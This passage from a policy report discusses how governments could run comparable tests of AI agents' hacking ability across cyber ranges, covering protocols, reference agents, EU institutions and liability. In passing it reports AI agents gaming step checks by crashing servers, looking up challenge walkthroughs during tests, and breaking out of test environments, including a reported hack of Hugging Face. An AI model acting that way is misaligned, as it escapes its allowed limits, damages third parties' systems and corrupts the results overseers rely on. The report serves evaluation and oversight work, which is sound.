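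Distance between ranges need not slow an AI test much. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) limits agents attacking a network from inside to 500 actions and two hours. If every action had to cross a link with the 46-millisecond delay that Vallaots measured between Estonia and the Czech Republic, a full run would lose 23 seconds of its two hours. A network scan would lose more time, because a single command can send thousands of messages. The host can avoid this by putting the agent's attack machine on the range, so that only the commands and their results cross the border.

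Several governments may also want the range at the same time. SpecterOps, the security firm that worked on AISI's ranges, offers to host many copies at once through *Cyber Ranges for AI*. This would shorten the wait, but the host would have to check that the copies didn't slow each other down.

The only way to test whether different ranges give the same result is to rebuild the scenario at each site. The nearest precedent is from 2025, when three governments ran the same short hacking tasks, but they didn't publish their baseline scores side by side. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it moved its tests to different software and re-estimated the abilities of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which is mildly encouraging. But those margins were wide, and METR changed its set of tasks at the same time,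 so this is weak evidence that the software made no difference.

When only one site has certain equipment, such as real breaker controllers, running a scenario across linked sites can make the test more realistic. An agent that copes well with a software imitation might struggle with the physical device.

However, linking two sites doesn't make the result any more comparable. The sites produce one score between them, so statistically they are a single laboratory. If the agent completes four of the company's five steps, there is no second result to show whether it would have done the same elsewhere.

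The partners could get a second result by swapping roles, with the south hosting the office and the north hosting the control room. But each site would then have built both halves and could run the whole company without the tunnel. The tunnel could also fail during a run, so the partners would need a rule on whether to count interrupted runs.

Linking ranges is therefore worthwhile for questions about equipment that only one partner has. To compare scores, each site should run the complete scenario, which doesn't require a network connection to the others.

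### What a shared protocol would fix

A shared protocol would first require every site to load the same disk images, because a scenario file in a language such as EDL-FG leaves too many details unspecified. Sites would compare the images' digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters an image. The protocol would also have to cover the reset procedure and the behaviour of any simulated staff.

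The sites don't need identical servers, but they do need enough computing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap in scores of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now run each task with plenty of spare capacity, then choose a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Range operators could set a minimum for processors and memory in the same way, and any site that meets it could take part.

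The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI, a research group, changed the scaffold on a set of coding tasks, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) concludes that those two scaffolds made no great difference for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

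Differences in token use between scaffolds may be part of the explanation. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds each. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each solved task. Under a fixed budget, a model with the less efficient scaffold could run out of tokens halfway through an attack that it might complete with a more generous one. Institutes that agree on a token budget therefore also need to agree on the scaffold. They should also specify how to count tokens, including whether text that the model rereads at every step counts again.

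The protocol should also fix the model's version and provider, and state whether the developer's safeguards are on, since a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a service that passes requests to several providers and could use four-bit precision for one request and eight-bit for the next without telling the user. The lower precision can change the results. According to the same paper, providers also mean different things by "low", "medium" and "high" reasoning effort.

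For the step checks, the institutes have to decide which ways of completing a step are valid. NIST searched the logs of its own cyber tests for cheating. In at least 4.8 per cent of the logs from one benchmark, agents got credit for crashing the target server without exploiting the intended flaw. On the electricity company's network, an agent might cut the power by crashing the controller instead of opening the breakers. One institute could count this as a success and another as a fault. Either rule is defensible, but all the sites have to use the same one.

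Institutes also need records that let them trace a disagreement to its cause. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found 28 prompts that both systems it examined had failed, but the records didn't show whether the tasks were too hard or the systems lacked something they needed. It recommends giving every run an identifier that links the prompt, output, score, configuration and computing resources. It also proposes a fixed list of reasons for failure and scoring by people who don't know which system they are judging.

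The partners should write all this down before they begin. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this preregistration. Researchers agree on their objectives and experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start working with the model. In a joint test, this would prevent an institute from changing the step checks after seeing that its favoured model had done badly.

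### A reference agent at every site

Even with a detailed protocol, somebody has to check that the sites match. Laboratories do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends each laboratory the same sample and compares the results to find laboratories with a problem. The equivalent for ranges is a reference agent, one fixed model and scaffold that every site runs on its copy of the scenario.

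Suppose, in another invented example, that the reference agent averages 20 steps in the north and 26 in the south, while a new model averages 24 and 29. The new model's raw scores differ by five steps between the sites, but it beats the reference agent at both, by four steps in the north and three in the south. Reporting the lead over the reference agent therefore reduces the difference between sites from five steps to one.

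This correction adds error because the reference agent's average is uncertain. In the earlier example with three sites, subtracting a ten-run reference average would remove a site effect with a variance of 6.8 and add chance variation with a variance of 2.5, which is a clear improvement. But if the between-site variance had been only 1, the correction would have made the comparison worse by adding more variance than it removed. Institutes should therefore use the reference agent mainly to find and repair differences between ranges, and adjust scores only if a large difference remains.

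The correction also assumes that a site affects every agent equally, which may not be true. In the Network's joint exercise, removing the Bash tool hurt one model more than the other. A strong agent may also get past a fault that stops the reference agent. An agent that already scores near the top of the scale has little room to extend its lead over the reference agent. Testing with two reference agents of different strengths would reveal some of these problems.

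An open-weight model would suit the role best, because its developer can't alter or withdraw the sites' copies. NIST lists the stability of the test object among the things to consider when planning a comparison of laboratories. METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The sites would still need to run the model with the same software and number format.

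An agent with fixed weights still varies somewhat between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on open-weight models, follows the recommendation to run each task several times and to calculate beforehand how many runs are needed. Ten runs of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones would cost about $460 at AISI's July estimate, so each site could afford a set of ten before and after every major test. A difference between the two sets would suggest that the range had drifted during the test.

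### Identical ranges or varied ones

Identical ranges make results easier to compare, but they narrow what governments can learn from them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. For ranges, the wider universe would be company networks in general. If ten governments each run a copy of the same 32-machine network, they can measure very precisely how an agent performs on that network, but they learn little about how it would perform on others, because every copy has the same weaknesses in the same places.

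A range shared by many sites is more likely to leak into a later model's training data, because more sites and more runs create more opportunities for a leak. One leak then spoils the results at every site. NIST has already found models looking up walkthroughs of hacking challenges during tests. Running a closed model creates another risk, because every command the agent sends and much of what it finds pass through the developer's servers.

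Secrecy helps to some extent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's programme, announced in July 2026, keeps its test data from developers. ISED recommends withholding part of a test and comparing scores on the released and withheld parts. For ranges, an institute could keep one network private and look for models that do much better on the shared network than expected from their results on the private one. Such a gap would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the shared network had leaked, since that network might be easier for the model.

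Identical ranges also become too easy at the same time. Once agents complete a range in every run, having more copies of it doesn't help rank them. A harder range would, but its scores wouldn't be directly comparable with earlier ones. Similarly, scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 aren't directly comparable with those on version 3.0, because version 4.0 dropped the tasks that had become too easy. The partners could relate scores from the old and new ranges by running the same reference agents on both before retiring the old one.

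One compromise is to create variants of a single design. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* recommends families of tasks with the same objective, environment and tools but attacks of different lengths. For the electricity company, the sites could also change the names, addresses and passwords in each variant, which would make a memorised solution less useful. Changing the planted flaws would give more variety but could make one variant much harder than another. The partners would therefore have to run the reference agent on each variant first.

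Results from ranges with different designs are harder to compare, though NIST's common scale for cyber tests might help. A gain of 400 points on it means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, which would raise an agent's chance of success from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. Such a scale works best with many tasks and with models that have attempted several of the same ones, so a handful of ranges would give only rough estimates.

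*Introducing SOLVE+*, from the AI security company Irregular, presents version 0.5 of a system meant to score the difficulty of entire attacks directly. The system could help institutes choose ranges of roughly similar difficulty, but running the same agents on each range would be better evidence that the scores correspond.

Governments could therefore use one common range to check their sites and several varied ranges to judge the models. The common range would stay the same as long as the partners needed it for checking, even after the strongest agents had solved it, provided the reference agents still sometimes failed. Each institute would also run new models on at least one other range, private if possible. If an agent did badly on all the other ranges but well on the common one, the partners should be reluctant to treat its score there as a measure of general hacking skill.

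## Who could run common AI intrusion assessments, and what stands in the way?

Someone has to keep the common range unchanged and settle disputes over the common protocol. Whoever takes on the job would need a mandate to judge AI models, members who accept the results, a suitable range and access to the models. Several European and allied bodies have two or three of these, but none has all four.

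### The Commission's two projects

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) includes two projects relevant to AI intrusion tests. One is an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which must cover cybersecurity. The other is a secure platform where European organisations can test AI tools on cyber ranges.

The Commission wants the evaluation capacity because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Even the plan's evidence on how fast AI hacking is improving comes from Britain's AISI. The new body would measure what models can do and how well their developers' safeguards work. Its reports would help the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, but the new body would have no power to certify that a model complies with the law.

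The European Commission will use a call to choose who builds this capacity, and it has not named a host or a budget. Its press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 2027 as the year the capacity should start work. That would be quick for a European range project. CITADEL Range, for instance, is due to finish five years after the Commission published the call for it.

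ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will run the testing platform with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The platform's users will be public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies. Before they give an AI tool access to their real systems, they need to know whether it can find weaknesses or respond to an attack.

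The platform will reuse existing ranges where it can, and its organisers will develop new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can pledge their own test environments and may receive combined findings in return. The JRC also has a platform it could upgrade for the purpose. If enough companies make pledges, the platform could include more civilian ranges than any earlier European project assembled.

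But the European Commission keeps the two projects apart. The platform is for learning how to use AI in defence, and the Commission says it is not for judging general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission argues that the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources. On the electricity company's network, a platform user might test whether a model notices an intruder on the clerk's computer and locks the stolen account in time, while an evaluator would make the model the intruder and measure how far it got.

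The separation may prove wasteful, since the same fourteen machines could serve both purposes, but it also has advantages. For example, a power company might hesitate to lend its test network if regulators could use the results against one of its suppliers. The Commission has not said whether the evaluation capacity may use the platform's ranges. If it may not, the new evaluators might have to build their own.

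Common assessments would need more than borrowed ranges, because the platform's rules would make scores hard to compare. ENISA will decide who can take part and combine the results. Participants will supply their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. Two power companies could therefore test the same model on the same range with different scaffolds and token budgets. These rules suit operators with different needs, but a common assessment would have to standardise nearly everything the rules leave to participants.

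The platform is due by the end of 2026, a date the Commission's technology chief repeated when she presented the plan (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). ENISA and the JRC were still building it on 9 October, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). They do not appear to have announced its opening by early December.

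Both bodies have started testing models anyway. ENISA is trying out a couple of Chinese open-weight models and has access to advanced ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The JRC is studying Chinese, American and European models. However, a Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, so those tests are unlikely to produce intrusion scores that AISI could compare with its own.

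### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models, including the rules on cyber misuse. It can ask a developer for information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

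This gives the AI Office a stronger position than the American government, whose testing framework is voluntary. But the power belongs to the Commission, so it doesn't entitle a British or Japanese institute in a common assessment to access the same model. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to switch off its safeguards or supply 100 million tokens for every run. With ordinary customer access, testers might measure how often a model refuses to attack but learn little about how well it can attack.

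The AI Office has also sought outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a 2025 tender worth 9.08 million euros, divided into six contracts. The contractor for cyber offence would hold workshops on how attacks might happen, develop evaluation tools, monitor the risk, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template. Another contract covers software and infrastructure for testing AI agents on many benchmarks.

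An equal split would give each contract about 1.5 million euros, though the actual shares may differ. That would pay for many runs at AISI's prices, but skilled people also need months to build a range. The reference procedure may be the most useful part of the cyber contract for making test results comparable. If the AI Office shared it with the International Network, other governments could follow the same steps without waiting for a European range.

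Developers will probably arrange most external evaluations. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, they should use qualified, independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and send any reports from those evaluators to the AI Office. They could choose the new EU capacity as one of these evaluators.

If developers can choose their evaluators under this arrangement, one that wanted its model to look harmless could pick an evaluator with an especially difficult range or a poor scaffold. The AI Office planned a workshop for July 2026 on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The workshop's scope excluded experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model under the AI Act, who come under separate rules. Rules on independence would help, but a common test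 protocol would do more to stop developers from choosing test conditions that suit them.

### The other candidates

The Commission's two projects are not the only possible homes for a common assessment. The candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Mandate | Membership | Ranges | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Assess models' risks and safeguards | An EU body; role of other countries not settled | None assigned yet | Through developers |
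| ENISA and JRC platform | Test AI for defensive work | EU bodies, member states and critical sectors | Existing civilian ranges | Participants bring their own |
| PESCO project | Pool ranges for training, exercises and research | Eight EU states, plus Switzerland | Members' national ranges | None reported |
| NATO | Collective defence | Allies, with partners in exercises | CR14 in Estonia | None reported for evaluating models |
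| International Network | Develop common testing methods | Nine countries and the EU | None of its own | Through its members |
| National institutes | Set by each government | One country each | Several in Britain; little disclosed elsewhere | Through developers, or by downloading open-weight models |

The PESCO project has cyber ranges, but its task is poorly suited to running common AI assessments. The project hopes to automate activities including testing, validation and experimentation, so its members could argue that AI assessments fall within its remit. However, it mentions AI only as a technology that the ranges might help to develop, and it had reported no permanent federation by mid-2026. Its members' ranges would be more useful as extra sites for a test that someone else designed.

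NATO could offer a single range that allies already know how to access. The European Commission wants to strengthen its exchanges with NATO on frontier AI in cyber operations, partly through a planned NATO centre of excellence on AI, but exchanging views is far less than running a common test. NATO would also be an awkward host for the Network's Asian members, some of which have taken part in NATO exercises only as partners.

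The International Network has the mandate best suited to running common assessments. AISI coordinates it, the AI Office takes part, and three of its members have already run the same hacking tasks in a joint exercise. The Commission calls it an important platform for developing common methods. But it depends on its members for everything a range test requires, including machines and access to models.

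National institutes can supply both. AISI has the ranges and the longest public record of using them, so it could start soonest. But a test that one government designs, hosts and scores is still a national test, even if many allies receive the results. It would probably work best for the Network to agree on the protocol and for several institutes to run the tests, with the EU joining them once its evaluation capacity exists.

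The Commission also plans to promote cooperation on evaluation in the G7 and in talks with individual countries. Small groups can move quickly. According to GOV.SI, Slovenia and Croatia linked their ranges outside any multinational project, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 involved only Britain and the United States. Two or three institutes could therefore test a protocol before asking the whole Network to adopt it.

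### Governance and liability

Christou and colleagues, citing *Navigating cyber range federations* by Lal, Yamin and Spathoulas (2026), note that technical problems are only part of what makes a federation difficult. They also list governance, trust, legal constraints and long-term funding, but discuss none of them at length. The records of earlier projects give a better idea of what these involve.

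Agreements such as the EDA project's memorandum of understanding can settle who may book a range, but an AI assessment raises harder questions, such as who decides whether to repeat runs disrupted by a technical fault. If the login server fails during two of a French institute's ten runs, the French testers shouldn't make that decision after seeing the scores, and neither should the host if it was at fault.

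A high intrusion score could lead the AI Office to demand expensive safeguards or even ask a developer to withdraw a model. The developer would therefore have good reason to look for faults in the range. AISI itself found one in Zero Energy. Partners would need a procedure for hearing such complaints without letting a developer delay publication indefinitely.

Liability is harder still to settle. Stanciuc reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one of several cases in which agents broke out of their test environments. In a common assessment, a British institute might run an American model on an Estonian range, and the agent might damage a German company's server. The company could blame the institute for its instructions, the developer for its model or the host for its firewall. The platform's rule that participants answer for their own methods would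 not settle who is liable if the host had left a route to the internet open.

Good records would at least show what went wrong. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) lists the security needs of different cyber range users. For partners in a federation, these needs include strict boundary controls, checks on who is acting across ranges, and the ability to restrict or cut a link. The paper also calls for logs of administrators' actions, which partners could use to tell whether the Estonian host changed the firewall or the British testers asked for the opening.

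They would still have to agree in advance on who pays. The easiest solution is for each institute to rebuild the scenario in its own country, because its own government would then be responsible for the range, the staff and the agent's connection.

### Classified ranges and closed models

Military ranges such as CR14 are attractive because their operators already know how to keep secrets, but a range cleared for classified exercises may still be unsuitable for testing AI.

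A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the agent on the range has to send the results of each command to the developer and wait for the next instruction. A classified network would not normally allow that traffic. The developer could install a copy of the model on accredited machines, but it would be handing over its most valuable asset. Testers can avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own secure computers, as the JRC does.

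The best way to test closed models is to keep the scenario unclassified. The electricity company is invented, so its network contains no national secrets and its passwords are useless outside the range. The scores may still be sensitive, but testers can protect a report without putting the whole range on a classified network. The lack of an EU-wide range for classified exercises is therefore less of an obstacle to AI tests than it seems.

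To compare results, partners need to exchange everything that the shared protocol fixes, along with the outcome and faults of every run. They can keep their own ranges and their defenders' methods private, and need to share full attack transcripts only to explain why their results disagree. Combined outcomes of the kind ENISA plans to compile for its platform would not be enough, because partners cannot calculate the difference between sites from a single total.

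### Partners outside the EU

An EU body would leave out some of the most important partners, including Britain, which has the most published experience of testing AI on ranges, and the American companies that make the leading closed models. Some EU projects can admit non-EU participants, but slowly or on limited terms. Switzerland needed the Council's approval to join the PESCO project and received it three and a half years after the project began. The EDF can support Norwegian companies, one of which coordinates FACT, but KIOS CoE describes CITADEL Range as a project of 36 partners from 19 EU member states.

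In its Action Plan, the European Commission wants evaluation expertise and infrastructure inside the EU so that Europe depends less on others, but it also wants to work with like-minded countries and lists model evaluation as a priority for talks with them. It hasn't said whether an institute from one of those countries could join the new evaluation capacity or only exchange results with it.

A common test can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't require a common budget or legal body. Britain could pay for its own site and the EU for another, and both could follow a protocol agreed in the Network. They would need a contract to share machine images and results, but that is much simpler than admitting Britain to an EU defence programme.

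### Paying for ranges after the grant

European range projects tend to end when their grants do. ECHO and FORESIGHT stopped reporting in 2023, and ACTING, which depends on range owners offering services through it, is due to finish this month. If a range closes, a training customer can switch to another course, but a group of AI testers would no longer be able to compare its new results with its old ones.

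CITADEL Range may have better prospects. Its partners are adding tools to ranges that countries already maintain, and KIOS CoE says more than 19 defence ministries are helping to pay. Those ministries have a reason to keep using the tools after 2029, but less reason to pay for AI assessments, which mainly serve regulators and civilian agencies.

AI testers also have to replace ranges that still work, because new models may solve them on first use, as happened with Zero Energy. If the budget covered only servers and repairs, the partners would be left with a range they could no longer use to distinguish between the best models. They would also need money for a new range, perhaps every year, and people who can design one.

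Such people are expensive. The Future of Life Institute reported that Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies. He was talking about the national authorities that enforce the AI Act, but testing institutes need many of the same specialists. A few countries could afford a good range team of their own, but most would do better to contribute staff or money to someone else's.

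### Who decides which models governments can test

Developers increasingly choose who can use their most capable models for security work. The European Commission accepts that there may be good safety reasons for this, but complains that developers often don't explain how they choose. In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Euronews, 2026), Luca Bertuzzi describes the Action Plan as mostly recommendations and notes that Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos.

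The Commission plans to address this with a European Blueprint for access, due in the last quarter of 2026. It will suggest which organisations should qualify, how developers can identify them and what security they should have. It will impose no new obligations on developers. The Commission may also explore buying access jointly with member states.

Even organisations that qualify may not get the access an intrusion test requires. The Blueprint is for cybersecurity work, so a hospital might receive a model to search its own systems for weaknesses, under terms that keep most safeguards on. An evaluator needs permission to have the model attack a whole network, and would want that permission to cover every institute in the group.

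Access can also end without warning. The Blueprint should include a plan for when a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. If that happened after the British and German runs but before the French ones, the French institute could not just test the next version instead. A joint protocol should therefore require every site to secure access to the same version for the whole test period before anyone starts. The AI Office could help the European sites by using its power to request access, but it can't compel an American authority to let a model leave the country.

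### One common capacity or separate national tests?

The best argument for a common capacity is that most governments can't do this work alone. Few have a range for testing AI agents, and fewer have staff who could build one as hard as Zero Energy. A shared team could test a model once and give every member the full results. It would also have more influence over developers, because they can't easily ignore a body representing the whole EU market. They have little reason to negotiate separately with dozens of small institutes.

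However, a single team's mistakes would affect everyone. If all of Europe had relied on AISI's misconfigured copy of Zero Energy, there would have been no second site to reveal the error. A common capacity should therefore share its staff and methods widely but have at least one independent institute repeat its most important tests.

Governments that prefer separate tests can argue that they are faster and more independent. Britain and the United States published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, while the states in the EDA project needed 16 months to finish their requirements and a draft architecture. A national institute can also use secret information about its country's networks and choose the attacks that most worry its government. And it can check an ally's claims, as Campus Cyber wanted a European institute to do for Mythos Preview.

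An institute that tests models independently of allies may still be influenced by domestic interests. Zenner also suggested that governments may hesitate to enforce the AI Act against companies they are investing in, and an institute might face similar pressure when it tests a national champion. Two governments also can't settle a disagreement by comparing separate tests if their ranges, scaffolds and token budgets all differ. Institutes can run a small common test and still keep their speed and secrecy for most of their work. Each would need to contribute some staff time and agree to keep one range unchanged.
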